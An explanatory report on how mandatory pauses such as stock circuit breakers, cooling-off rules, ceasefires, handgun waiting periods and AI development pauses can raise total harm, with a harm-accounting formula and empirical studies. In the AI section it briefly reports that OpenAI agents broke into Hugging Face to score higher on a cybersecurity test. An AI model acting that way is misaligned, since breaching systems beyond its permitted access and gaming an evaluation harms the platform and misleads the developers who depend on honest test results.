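# When Mandatory Pauses and Cooling-Off Periods Increase Total Harm

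## What is a mandatory pause, and how can it raise total harm?

A mandatory pause is a temporary stop that someone in authority imposes on people or systems that would otherwise continue. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall sharply. Some laws make people wait before a purchase or a divorce goes through, and outside powers sometimes press two armies to hold their fire for a week. The usual argument is that something is going wrong, or soon may, and that a pause gives people time to reconsider, learn more or make repairs. This often works, but a pause can also cause harm, much of it in the days before the pause starts, after it ends, or in places it does not cover. The total can exceed the harm that the pause prevents.

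Trading halts are the most mechanical kind of mandatory pause. A circuit breaker, for example, is an exchange rule that stops trading once prices have moved by a set amount. A cooling-off period is a legally required wait before a decision takes effect, or a period in which the person can undo it. The Cooling-Off Rule of the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, gives buyers three days after certain sales to cancel them. It covers sales made in places such as the buyer's home or a hotel room, where a salesperson can apply pressure.

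In a ceasefire, a party to a war commits to stopping the violence, temporarily or permanently. Many ceasefires are small, and UN Peacemaker, the United Nations' website for mediators, describes growing interest in partial, temporary, local or humanitarian ones where comprehensive talks are not yet possible. Chatham House, a London research institute, points out that the laws of war neither define ceasefires nor require anyone to adopt them. A ceasefire is therefore mandatory only when someone forces it on the fighters.

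AI has brought two newer kinds of pause. One is halting an AI agent in the middle of a task, which its operator or a monitoring program can do. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks in several steps by using tools and acting on other systems. The other is a development moratorium, which stops the making of more capable systems but leaves existing ones running. It can be hard to tell whether a pause in AI is mandatory or voluntary. In July 2026, agents belonging to the AI company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By that account the company had little choice, but it still imposed the pause on itself.

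### Four design choices

The designer of a pause has to decide what triggers it, how long it lasts, whom and what it covers, and what has to happen before it ends. For US stock market circuit breakers, all four are set in advance. *Stock market circuit breakers*, a guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, lists the triggers as falls of 7%, 13% and 20% from the previous day's close in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A fall that reaches 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. halts trading for 15 minutes. The halt covers the whole US market, so investors can't sell the same shares on another American exchange. It ends when the time is up, regardless of whether investors have calmed down.

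A draft treaty on AI makes nearly the opposite choices. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt dangerous advances in AI while preserving access to current, safe applications. Governments would have to agree to the halt; a numerical threshold would not trigger it automatically. According to the paper, the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. The halt would have no fixed length and would last until someone judged that development could go ahead without catastrophic risks.

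Many possible pauses fall between the two. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but also proposes a compulsory waiting period. Under the terms that Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable new model to enhance the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could make the wait much longer. This is a mandatory pause with narrow coverage. People who say they are for or against "a pause" may therefore disagree more or less than they appear to, depending on how they would make the four choices.

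### Counting the harm

Total harm means all the harm that occurs before, during and after a pause, including harm that has moved elsewhere, compared with what would have happened without it. The change is a short sum:

Net change in harm = early action + harm during the pause + displacement + rebound − prevented harm

When the first four terms together exceed the last one, the pause has backfired.

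A hosepipe ban has all five. Suppose a water company with a low reservoir announces on Thursday that nobody may use a hose from Monday. Over the weekend, households soak their lawns and fill their paddling pools. This is *early action*, and it depends on people seeing the pause coming. Traders watching an index slide towards a circuit breaker's threshold can also see a pause coming, and economists call the resulting rush to trade the magnet effect.

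Once the ban begins, seedlings die and a window cleaner loses a week's pay. These losses are *harm during the pause*, the damage done because a useful activity has stopped or people are stuck in a bad situation. If the company acted on a faulty gauge, the window cleaner loses the money for nothing, which is the harm from a false alarm.

Some gardeners drive to a relative's house in the next district and fill their cans there, which is an example of *displacement*. It also happens in financial markets. *The information content of trading halts*, a study of the New York Stock Exchange, reports that when trading in one company's shares was halted, trading volume and trading costs rose significantly for related companies whose shares kept trading.

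When a watering ban ends, everybody waters their parched lawns on the same evening and uses more water than on a normal one. This surge is called *rebound*. It can come from preparation during the pause as well as from pent-up demand. Chatham House notes that pauses in fighting let the two sides reposition and resupply their forces. The equivalent worry in AI is called *overhang*, in which better chips and algorithms accumulate while a rule restricts training, and developers then use them all at once.

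*Prevented harm* is the water that people would have used on lawns and now never will. If a family fills its pool a week late, the ban has only delayed that use, so it counts as neither prevented harm nor rebound. The rebound term should include only the harm beyond this delayed use. Delayed use is the easiest part to miscount, because a pause that only delays harm seems to prevent all of it until the pause ends.

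The formula needs a common unit, so combining litres of water with a window cleaner's wages requires a judgement about what each is worth. Some terms can also be negative. For example, people made to stop for a while may lose the habit, in which case the "rebound" is a further fall in harm.

Suppose an activity does 10 units of harm a day, and a government announces a five-day pause, which prevents 50 units. People rush to act before it starts, which adds 15 units. The pause itself does 20 units of damage, harm in a neighbouring region that the rule does not cover rises by 10, and a rebound after the pause adds 15. Total harm therefore rises by 10 units (15 + 20 + 10 + 15 − 50).

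| Units of harm | Five days before | Five days of the pause | Five days after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the pause | 50 | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| With the pause, where it applies | 65 | 20 | 65 | 150 |
| With the pause, extra harm next door | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Counting harm only during the five days of the pause, and only where the rule applies, makes the pause look like a success, because harm is 20 units instead of 50, a 60% reduction. Comparing those days with the five before them makes the drop look even larger, because early action has raised the earlier total to 65. When harm returns to 65 after the pause ends, an observer would naturally conclude that the government lifted the pause too soon.

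Small changes in design would have prevented the increase in harm. If the government had acted without warning, the 15 units of early action would not have occurred, and the pause would have reduced total harm by 5 units. If the rule had instead covered the neighbouring region, there would have been no displacement, and the pause would have broken even.

### Measuring against what would have happened otherwise

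The top row of the table is known only because the case is invented. In real life, a pause either happens or it does not, and the harm that would have occurred otherwise has to be estimated.

The obvious before-and-after comparison is usually a bad estimate of a pause's effect, because authorities impose pauses when things are already going badly. The comparison attributes to the pause any deterioration that would have happened anyway, and any improvement that came because the trouble had already peaked.

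In 2016, tuna boats had about two months between the announcement of the Northeast Canyons and Seamounts Marine National Monument, a protected area off the north-eastern United States, and the date they had to leave. *Fishing activity before closure, during closure, and after reopening* tracked the vessels and found several inside the boundary during those two months, although none had fished there at that time of year in 2014 or 2015. Fishing rose just as much in nearby waters that were going to stay open, so good fishing that autumn is a simpler explanation than a rush to beat the ban. The comparison isn't conclusive, because boats that came for a last trip could also have fished in the nearby waters. Still, anyone who looked only inside the boundary would have counted the extra fishing as harm caused by the announcement, which it probably was not.

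The most common method for estimating a rule's effect uses places that adopted the rule at different times. Researchers measure how harm changed in each adopter and subtract the change over the same period in places that had not yet adopted the rule. Economists call this difference-in-differences. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, describe it as arguably the most popular research design of its kind. Much of the evidence on waiting-period laws comes from this method.

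When a rule takes effect at different times in different places, the older way of calculating a difference-in-differences estimate can give some effects a negative weight. In the worst case, a rule that raised harm everywhere appears to have lowered it. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to rerun 1,430 estimates from 116 economics papers and compared the older calculation with two newer ones. The sign flipped in 12% of comparisons with one newer method and in 15% with the other. Most of those flips could be noise, because the sign changed and the two estimates differed by a statistically significant amount in only 3% to 4% of comparisons. Use of the older method is therefore not enough reason to dismiss a study of a waiting period.

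A more serious problem for pauses is that all of these calculations, including the newer ones, assume that the places would have followed parallel paths without the rule and that nobody reacts before it begins. Early action violates the second assumption. Displacement also distorts the comparison, because it worsens outcomes in the comparison region.

In the invented case, harm in the pausing region drops from 65 to 20, a fall of 45. Suppose that the neighbour has the same normal level of harm and goes from 50 to 60, a rise of 10. A researcher who took the five days before the pause as the baseline would compare the two changes and report that the pause had cut harm by 55 units. In fact it raised harm by 10. The estimate is wrong because it treats both the early rush and the displaced harm as benefits of the pause.

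Researchers can correct for early action if they know roughly when it began. In *Staggered Adoption DiD Designs with Misclassification and Anticipation*, Augustin, Gutknecht and Liu (2025) propose a method and apply it to Indonesian schools, which switched at different times to a computer-based exam meant to stop cheating. They estimate that about 15% of schools in 2018, and up to 30% in 2019, changed their behaviour before the switch. The effect on scores was slightly larger when measured from the actual change than from the recorded date, because the early schools were already doing what the policy was meant to achieve. People who rush to beat a pause do the opposite, so measuring from the recorded date makes the rule look more effective than it is. Augustin and colleagues also found signs that at least one group of schools was not on a parallel path to begin with, which the correction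 does not fix.

When a pause covers a single company for an hour, there are no early and late adopters to compare, so researchers compare it with moments that resembled it in every way they can measure but had no pause. Lee, Ready and Seguin (1994), in *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts*, paired each halt with "pseudohalts", periods of uninterrupted trading that matched the halt's time of day, length and size of price move relative to the market. On the first full trading day after a real halt, trading volume was 230% higher than after a pseudohalt, and volatility, the size of the price swings, was 50% to 115% higher. The extra volatility faded within hours, while the extra volume lasted into the third day.

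Matching a halt with a pseudohalt that had the same price move is far better than comparing a halted share with its own quiet morning, but the match can miss other differences. An exchange may halt a share because important news is on its way, while the pseudohalt may have had no such news behind it. The news, rather than the halt, could then explain the wild trading afterwards. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern across different types of halt and news, which helps, but they also found that media coverage accounted for part of the effect.

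The effects of a pause that nobody has tried can only be estimated with models. A model can include harm in places where no one measures it and test the same pause under different assumptions, but it can't show which assumption is true. *Fisheries management in the face of uncertainty* estimated how closing parts of an estuary to net fishing would affect the number of Atlantic sturgeon caught by accident. If boats in the closed area simply stopped fishing, each of the four closures modeled in Albemarle Sound, North Carolina, would cut the sturgeon catch by between 18% and 32%. If the boats moved to open water instead, the benefit always shrank, and only one of the four closures still reduced the catch under every pattern of movement. By contrast, *Global expansion of marine protected areas and the redistribution of fishing effort* predicts that fishing would decline outside new protected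 areas as well as inside them, possibly because fish spill over the boundary and crews can make their usual catch with less effort.

Forecasts about AI depend unusually heavily on models. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had voluntarily delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement, which calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, modeled the effect of the same delay on AI progress if other research continues. In the median result, dangerous capabilities arrived two to three days later, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. A 60 to 90 day waiting period before new models could be used in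 AI research had a much larger effect, delaying the full automation of that research by about two months. That figure is the middle of a wide range and assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. The model does not estimate how much harm a two-month delay would prevent, which depends on what people do with the time.

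## Do stock market trading halts calm a fall or make it worse?

Exchanges record every trade to a fraction of a second, so economists can see what people do just before a pause and how quickly trading settles afterwards. The results differ widely between markets. In January 2016, a new circuit breaker in China shut the stock market on two of its first four days, and the regulator suspended it. In March 2020, the American circuit breaker halted trading four times in ten days, and trading resumed in an orderly way each time. Both rules began with a 15-minute halt after a sharp fall, but they differed in what happened if prices kept falling.

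### How a market-wide halt works

While American markets are open, a computer system compares the S&P 500 with its previous close every second. Each time the index was down 7% in March 2020, the system sent a message that stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds and about 900,000 options. Futures on the index, which are contracts to buy or sell it at a set price on a later date, stopped about a minute later. Staff at CME, the Chicago exchange that lists them, had to halt them by hand after hearing the news on a conference call. These details come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by the exchanges with advisers from large trading and investment firms. During the 15-minute halt, traders can still enter and cancel many orders. The exchange that lists each share then holds a reopening auction, which matches as many of the waiting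 orders as it can at a single price.

The rule dates from the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6% in a day. Trading broke down in places without anyone ordering a halt. The Brady Commission, the presidential task force that investigated the crash, concluded that planned halts were far better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". Under the first version of the rule, approved in 1988, a 250-point fall in the Dow (then about 12%) stopped trading for an hour, and a 400-point fall (about 19%) stopped it for two.

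One argument for a halt is that it can reduce forced selling. Many investors borrow to buy shares. When prices fall, their brokers demand extra cash as security (a margin call) and sell the shares of anyone who doesn't pay in time. *Critical Market Crashes* explains that a halt gives brokers time to reach their clients and collect either the cash or new instructions. Clients who pay during the halt avoid having their shares sold when trading resumes.

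A halt may also bring in buyers. When prices are swinging, people who think shares are cheap may stay out of the market because they can't tell what price their orders will get. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) traces this argument to work by Greenwald and Stein around 1990. A pause gives potential buyers time to notice the fall, and an auction gives them a better idea of the price. People can also use the time to check whether a rumour is true, or whether a faulty trading program caused the fall.

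All these arguments depend on prices having fallen too far or too fast. If the bad news is real, a halt only delays the price that buyers and sellers would have reached anyway. Meanwhile, people who want to sell have to keep a risk that somebody else might have been willing to take. In the 1987 crash, some of the largest cumulative losses were in France, Switzerland and Israel, which had strict circuit breakers. Those countries differed from others in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the breakers added to the losses, but it does suggest that strict breakers don't reliably protect against a crash.

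### Why traders might rush towards the threshold

In 1994 the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam published a model of how a circuit breaker could speed up the fall it is meant to interrupt. Some investors have to trade for reasons unrelated to what a share is worth. A pension fund, for example, may need cash by the end of the day. It would normally wait until there were plenty of buyers, but if it expects a halt, it sells immediately, and so do other funds in the same position. Because fewer buyers are present, the same sales push the price down further, which brings the halt closer. This can happen without panic, since each seller is acting sensibly given what the others are likely to do.

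Subrahmanyam's model assumes that these investors need to trade. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) instead models investors who choose how much to buy, sell and borrow. An early draft (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) explains the mechanism most simply. Two groups of investors disagree about how fast a company's dividend will grow. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy extra shares. Normally, they can keep this debt under control by selling a few shares whenever the price drops.

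During a halt, optimists can't sell shares to repay their debts. One who enters the halt with a large debt may find that, when trading resumes, the shares are worth less than the loan. To avoid this risk, optimists sell shares and repay their debts before the halt. Because they all sell at once, only pessimists are left to buy, and they will buy more shares only at a price they consider fair. The price therefore falls to the pessimists' valuation when the halt begins, however little money the pessimists have.

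Suppose optimists own 90% of the wealth and value a share at $100, while pessimists own 10% and value it at $90. In normal trading the price is the wealth-weighted average, about $99. At the moment of the halt it is $90, a drop of about $9. If the pessimists owned half the wealth, the normal price would be about $95 and the drop only about $5. Chen and his co-authors were surprised that the breaker adds more to volatility when pessimists own a smaller share of the wealth.

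Investors expect all this, so they start selling before the price reaches the threshold. As the price gets closer, each piece of bad news lowers it both because the company is worth less and because a halt has become more likely. Prices therefore swing more widely near the threshold than they would without a circuit breaker, which makes them more likely to hit it. In the model, this "magnet effect" is stronger early in the day, when a halt would leave investors stuck for longer. It also means that an exchange that counts how often its index fell by 5% in the years before it had a circuit breaker will underestimate how often a 5% breaker will stop trading.

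Circuit breakers also have benefits in the model, since they make extremely large daily price swings less common, which can spare some investors a forced sale. Whether a halt leaves people better off overall depends on why they were trading. When someone close to retirement sells shares to a buyer who can more easily afford a loss, the trade shares risk sensibly, and blocking it does harm. People trading on mistaken beliefs lose money on average, so stopping them may help. The 2017 draft focused on risk sharing and found that circuit breakers reduce welfare. The version that Chen and colleagues published in 2024 also includes irrational speculation, and in it circuit breakers can raise or lower welfare overall.

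The circuit breaker in the 2017 model closes the stock market for the rest of the day. The American rule does this only after a 20% fall, and its other halts last 15 minutes. Investors with borrowed money have far less to fear from a 15-minute halt, so the rush to repay debt should be much weaker. The model therefore fits best where a halt ends the trading day.

Chen and colleagues then looked for these patterns in S&P 500 futures trades from 2013 to 2020, as Vereckey describes in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an article from MIT's business school. They measured how far the market was from its nearest threshold at each moment. As the distance shrank, volatility and trading volume rose and sharp drops became more likely. Volatility also rose faster near the threshold. This fits the model, but large falls make markets volatile even without a circuit breaker. A market close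 to its 7% threshold has also just fallen by nearly 7%, so it is hard to separate the effect of the threshold from the effect of the fall.

Other research on the magnet effect is no more decisive. Sifat and Mohamad call the results since 2000 inconsistent and mixed. Market-wide halts are so rare that most researchers have studied individual shares or futures instead, and many early papers used one price per day, which can't reveal a rush that lasts a few minutes. Magnani and Munro (2018), in *Dynamic Runs and Circuit Breakers*, avoided the rarity problem by running a small laboratory market whose investors feared they might soon need to sell. When the news that players received over time was a poor guide to the true state of the market, circuit breakers had perverse effects on trading. This makes sense if the main benefit of a pause is the chance to learn something.

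### When the second threshold ends the day

The American circuit breaker stopped trading for the first time on 27 October 1997. Share prices had risen so much since 1988 that even the raised thresholds of 350 and 550 points were fairly modest falls. At 2:36 p.m. the Dow was down 350 points, or 4.54%, and trading stopped for half an hour. Trading resumed at 3:06, and the Dow lost another 200 points in 24 minutes. That triggered a second halt, and because it came in the last hour of trading, the market closed for the day.

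Staff at the SEC, the American stock market regulator, noted that the Dow had fallen by at least 4.54% on 11 earlier days since 1945, and they found little evidence of a breakdown that would have justified a halt. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group reported that many people thought the thresholds were too low and too close together, and that they suspected the prospect of an early close had added to the selling after the first halt.

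China adopted a similar design 18 years later. After a turbulent 2015, its securities regulator introduced a circuit breaker based on the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies. A 5% fall in the index would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would end it for the day.

The rule took effect on Monday, 4 January 2016. Chinese exchanges reopened after lunch at 1:00 p.m., and by about 1:12 the index was down 5% and trading paused. Trading resumed at about 1:27. About seven minutes later the index was down 7%, and the market closed almost an hour and a half early. On Thursday, 7 January, the market opened at 9:30 a.m., and the index was down 5% by about 9:42. Trading resumed at 9:57, and at about 10:00 the index was down 7% and the market closed. Investors had traded for only about 15 minutes. The regulator suspended the rule the same day.

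These two days are the best real-world example of the magnet effect. Once trading resumed after the first halt, anyone who wanted to sell that day had to do so before the index fell another two percentage points and the market shut. On 7 January the index took about 12 minutes to lose its first five percentage points, including any loss at the opening, and only three minutes to lose the next two. This doesn't prove that the rule sped up the fall. Sell orders can build up during a halt and all reach the market when it reopens, and the index might have fallen another two percentage points on bad news alone. No comparable Chinese market operated without the rule that week, so nobody can say how far prices would have fallen without it.

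### The American halts of March 2020

By 2020 the American thresholds for a halt were falls of 7%, 13% and 20%, and only a 20% fall ended the trading day. The market hit the 7% threshold four times in March as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. The table uses figures from the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
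| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The group concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Investors also kept trading. On the three mornings when a halt came soon after the market opened, the opening and reopening auctions together handled about as many shares as a normal opening auction in January. Prices became steadier after each reopening.

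The steadier prices are weaker evidence than they seem. Three of the four halts began within six minutes of the market's opening, and the group noted that the first 15 minutes of the day are often the most volatile. Prices would probably have steadied later in the morning anyway. The volatility of share prices also fell only to the level typical of that turbulent spring. The volatility of exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of investments that trade like shares, fell closer to January's calmer level.

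The working group also looked for a magnet effect, in which selling intensifies as the market nears a halt threshold. In 2016 a subcommittee advising the SEC had recommended raising the first threshold from 7% to 10%, citing signs that this had happened in China as the market approached its 7% limit. The working group disagreed, concluding that the available evidence did not support a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. On 11 March 2020 the S&P 500 fell 6.07% and then rebounded without reaching 7%. On 16 March it fell 12.18% without reaching 13%. On the other three days with halts, it kept falling after trading resumed and stopped at levels unrelated to any threshold.

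The two near misses are reasonable evidence against a strong magnet effect. The falls that continued after a halt are much weaker evidence, because the magnet effect concerns what happens before one. Three of the halts came so soon after the opening that traders had little time to rush to sell. Only the 18 March halt followed a slide during the day, which took about two hours. The group drew no conclusion about the 20% threshold, because the market has never reached it. In theory, the effect should be strongest there, because a 20% fall closes the market until the next day.

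Two other studies used detailed trading data from the same month. WFE, the trade body for the world's stock exchanges, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts rather than rushing to trade. After trading resumed, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. Exchanges have an interest in showing that their rules work, but *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* points in a similar direction. Using a difference-in-differences comparison, it found that prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider immediately after reopening. Trading volume also rose, with a particularly strong increase in purchases of the shares that had fallen most, which is what supporters of halts hope for.

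Vereckey reports, however, that Hui Chen, lead author of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the S&P 500 approached the threshold and thinks the market would probably have been fine without the halts. This is compatible with the more favourable studies, because a halt can go smoothly and attract buyers but still be unnecessary. The calm that followed is also hard to credit to the halts, because the US central bank cut interest rates to nearly zero on 15 March and announced a new lending programme two days later.

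The contrast between China and the United States fits the theory, although two countries are too few to confirm it.

An American investor who wanted to sell after the first halt knew that prices could fall another six percentage points before the next one, which would also last only 15 minutes. For a Chinese investor, a further fall of two points would end trading for the day.

### After trading resumes, and in markets that stay open

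A halt can add to harm after it ends as well as before it starts. Lee, Ready and Seguin found that trading was heavier and more volatile after single-company halts in New York, and the short burst of volatility after the March 2020 halts looks similar. Much of the extra volume is trading that the halt delayed, which does no harm in itself. The volatility is more harmful, because someone who has to trade in the first minutes after a halt may get a poor price.

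Halts in individual shares can also interfere with one another. After the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow dropped about 9% and recovered within minutes, American regulators introduced automatic pauses for single shares and funds whose prices move too far in a short time. On 24 August 2015 a steep fall at the opening set off more than 1,200 of these pauses. Bourgaize Murray's *Revisiting Circuit Breakers in the Wake of Black Monday* cites one commentator who thought the pauses had done little to slow the fall. When many shares stop at different times, it is hard to work out what a fund that holds them is worth, and so what to pay for it. The company that calculates the S&P 500 later changed its method to use prices from all exchanges. In March 2020 hardly any S&P 500 shares had paused individually before the market-wide halts began, so nearly everything stopped at once.

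Halting all trading at once also limits how much of it moves elsewhere. When one company's shares stopped trading in New York, trading volume and costs rose in the shares of related companies, according to *The information content of trading halts*. The same problem can occur between whole markets. Until April 2013, a sharp fall could have halted S&P 500 futures in Chicago while shares continued trading on exchanges in New Jersey. *The Random Walk of High Frequency Trading* (2014) uses a model to argue that traders would have moved to those share markets and made prices there extremely volatile. Regulators have since coordinated the two sets of halts, and in March 2020 the coordination worked well but imperfectly. About 4,400 contracts changed hands in Chicago after the halts were triggered but before staff stopped trading, and exchanges cancelled about 5,000 options trades that had arrived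 too late. American rules also cannot stop people from trading in other countries.

*Breaking news*, a 2026 paper on S&P 500 futures, found that prices mostly moved further after sudden news than the news justified. It presents this as a drawback of simple circuit breaker rules, which prevent prices from adjusting to news as it arrives.

### Ten halts in a year

South Korea has recently had far more market-wide trading halts than the United States. On 6 November 2026, its exchange stopped trading for 20 minutes from 9:03 a.m. after the main index, the KOSPI, fell more than 8%. It was the exchange's tenth circuit breaker of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). The fifth was on 26 June, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026), so the next five came within about 19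 weeks. The American circuit breaker stopped trading on only five days between 1988 and the end of March 2020.

Korea's 8% threshold is slightly wider than the American 7%, but how wide a threshold is in practice depends on how much the market normally moves. Chen thinks China's limits should have been wider than those in the United States because Chinese prices are more volatile. If limits are too tight, the selling that comes before a halt happens often, and the market becomes less stable. The number of Korean halts in 2026 doesn't show that this happened there, because a very volatile market would often fall by 8% even if its circuit breaker had no effect on traders.

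Korea also has a milder measure, called a sidecar, which stops only program trading, in which computers place orders for many shares at once. It begins when futures on an index of 200 large Korean companies have been down at least 5% for a minute. *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that the exchange used it on 23 November for the second trading day in a row. Program trading stopped for five minutes, while other trading could continue. This greatly reduces the harm during the pause, because people who urgently need to sell still can. But it could also signal that a full halt is near, which might encourage some of them to sell sooner.

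### Redesigning the halt

The simplest change is to move the thresholds, which American exchanges have done several times. The table compares the first two thresholds in each main version of the rule with those in China.

| Rule | First two thresholds | Gap between them | Length of first halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1988 | about 12% and 19% | 7 points | 1 hour |
| United States, 1997 | about 5.4% and 8.5% | 3 points | 30 minutes |
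| United States, April 1998 | 10% and 20% | 10 points | up to 1 hour |
| United States, current | 7% and 13% | 6 points | 15 minutes |
| China, January 2016 | 5% and 7% | 2 points | 15 minutes |

Markets reached the second threshold only under the two rules with the smallest gaps between thresholds. Under those rules, the first threshold halted trading on three days, and the market went on to reach the second on all three. Three days are too few to support a firm conclusion, and a smaller gap is easier to cross whether halts calm a fall or make it worse. Still, a wide gap has little downside and gives sellers less reason to hurry.

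Wider thresholds also have a drawback, because they can let trading continue through a disorderly fall. During the flash crash of 2010, the Dow fell 9%, which was short of the 10% threshold, so the circuit breaker did not halt trading. Exchanges then lowered the first threshold to 7%. In a market run, investors sell because they fear that others will sell first. *Circuit breakers and market runs* offers a model for choosing a threshold that contains a run without starting one. Any single threshold is a compromise, because a fall of a given size can come from panic or from real bad news.

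Some economists would therefore use a different trigger. In their model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* (2019), Lera, Sornette and Ulmann found that a halt tied to a set level of volatility had milder side effects than one tied to a price. Traders then have no particular price to race towards, although they could still see a halt coming when the market became turbulent. Chen suggests that regulators look for direct signs of disorderly trading. In 1992 Ananth Madhavan proposed a trigger based on recent trading volume and the gap between buying and selling prices. He also wanted the exchange to switch to periodic auctions instead of stopping trading completely, so that investors could keep trading and learn from the prices.

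These triggers are harder to understand and predict than a 7% fall. The people who run and use the American system value its simplicity, and they grew more comfortable with it during the halts of March 2020. Several had at first questioned whether trading should stop so soon after the opening, but they changed their minds after a few halts. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group recommended keeping the thresholds unchanged.

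Exchanges have made more progress on how a halt ends. Since October 2020, S&P 500 futures have resumed trading five minutes before shares do, so investors can see a price before the reopening auctions. CME also widened its overnight limit on those futures from 5% to 7%. Futures had hit the old limit before three of the four halts in March 2020, so nobody could tell from them whether shares were about to open down 5% or 10%.

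Some exchanges extend a reopening auction if its price would fall outside a set range, so that more orders can arrive. In March 2020, funds on exchanges with this rule were less likely to be paused again within five or 30 minutes of reopening than funds on an exchange without it. The funds may have differed in other ways, but Nasdaq, which had no such rule at the time, has since adopted one.

Overnight trading remains less well coordinated. In *Market-wide circuit breakers*, the trading firm Optiver proposes applying the same kind of halt to futures before the market opens and allowing them to reopen afterwards. A 2022 SEC release describes changes that require exchanges to take part in industry-wide tests of the circuit breaker and to submit an analysis and recommendations after any halt.

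## Do waiting periods prevent impulsive acts?

A waiting period gives a person time to find out whether they still want to do something. The best evidence that waiting periods work comes from American laws that make people wait for a handgun. Most studies find that these laws reduce gun suicides, and some find that they reduce homicides. Rights to cancel a purchase seem to achieve much less, and a forced break from gambling can leave people wanting to gamble more.

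### Why a wait might change someone's mind

People tend to expect that they will go on feeling much as they do now. *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) calls this projection bias. People usually know which way their feelings will change, but they underestimate how far. In one experiment the paper describes, office workers chose a snack to receive right after lunch a week later. Of the workers who had just eaten when they chose, 26% picked something unhealthy, such as crisps or a chocolate bar, compared with 42% of those who were hungry. When the snack was due late in the afternoon instead, 78% of hungry workers picked an unhealthy one. This suggests that hungry workers made some allowance for having eaten lunch by the time the snack arrived, but not enough.

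The paper's formula is a weighted average:

Predicted value = (1 − α) × true future value + α × value right now

α ranges from 0, for people who predict their future feelings correctly, to 1, for people who expect to feel exactly as they do today.

Suppose a tent costs $120, lasts for 100 days and is worth an average of $1 a day to a particular customer, so buying it would lose the customer $20. On a sunny Saturday in the shop, it feels worth $2 a day. If α is one half, the customer expects a value halfway between the two, $1.50 a day or $150 in all, and buys the tent. A week later the excitement has gone, and the customer sees the $20 loss and wants to return the tent. But if the wait is too short for the mood to pass and the tent still feels worth $1.50 a day, the customer expects $125 of use from it and keeps it.

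The bias can also stop people from buying things they would enjoy. Someone shopping on a wet Monday, for example, may turn down a tent. They can easily fix that mistake by buying the tent later. Undoing a purchase is harder, so one day of high enthusiasm can cause a lasting mistake.

Suicide is the extreme case because it is irreversible. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study of 168 cancer patients in end-of-life care, whose will to live fluctuated by an average of 30% within 12 hours and by more than 60% within 30 days. Giffords, an American group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, cites research in which most survivors of a suicide attempt had considered it only briefly, often for less than 24 hours. Survivors may have acted more impulsively than people who died, so this research may overstate how quickly the danger passes.

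### Waiting periods for handguns

Thirteen American states and the District of Columbia make buyers of at least some guns wait, according to Giffords. Florida's wait is three days and Minnesota's is 30. The United States has no national waiting period, so researchers can compare states.

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin collected every change to waiting-period laws between 1970 and 2014 for *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (2017). Using difference-in-differences, they estimated that a waiting period reduces gun homicides by about 17%, or 36 a year in an average state. It also appeared to reduce gun suicides by 7% to 11%. The homicide result held in every version of the calculation, but the suicide result did not hold when they allowed each state to have its own long-term trend.

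States may pass such laws when violence is about to fall anyway, so Luca and colleagues looked separately at a period when federal law imposed a wait on some states. In February 1994, the Brady Act introduced a five-day wait so that police could check handgun buyers' backgrounds. Nineteen states had a waiting period only because of this law, which switched to instant checks in November 1998. The estimated fall was again 17% for gun homicides, and 6% for gun suicides.

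This is stronger evidence than the first comparison. Because these 19 states started together, it also largely avoids the errors that different starting dates can cause. But many of them began checking buyers' backgrounds at the same time. The calculation includes a separate term for background checks, but this can separate the two effects only to the extent that enough states had one policy without the other. The classification of states also matters. Luca and colleagues classified 16 states differently from Jens Ludwig and Philip Cook, who studied the same law in 2000. They say their more accurate list made the homicide result robust.

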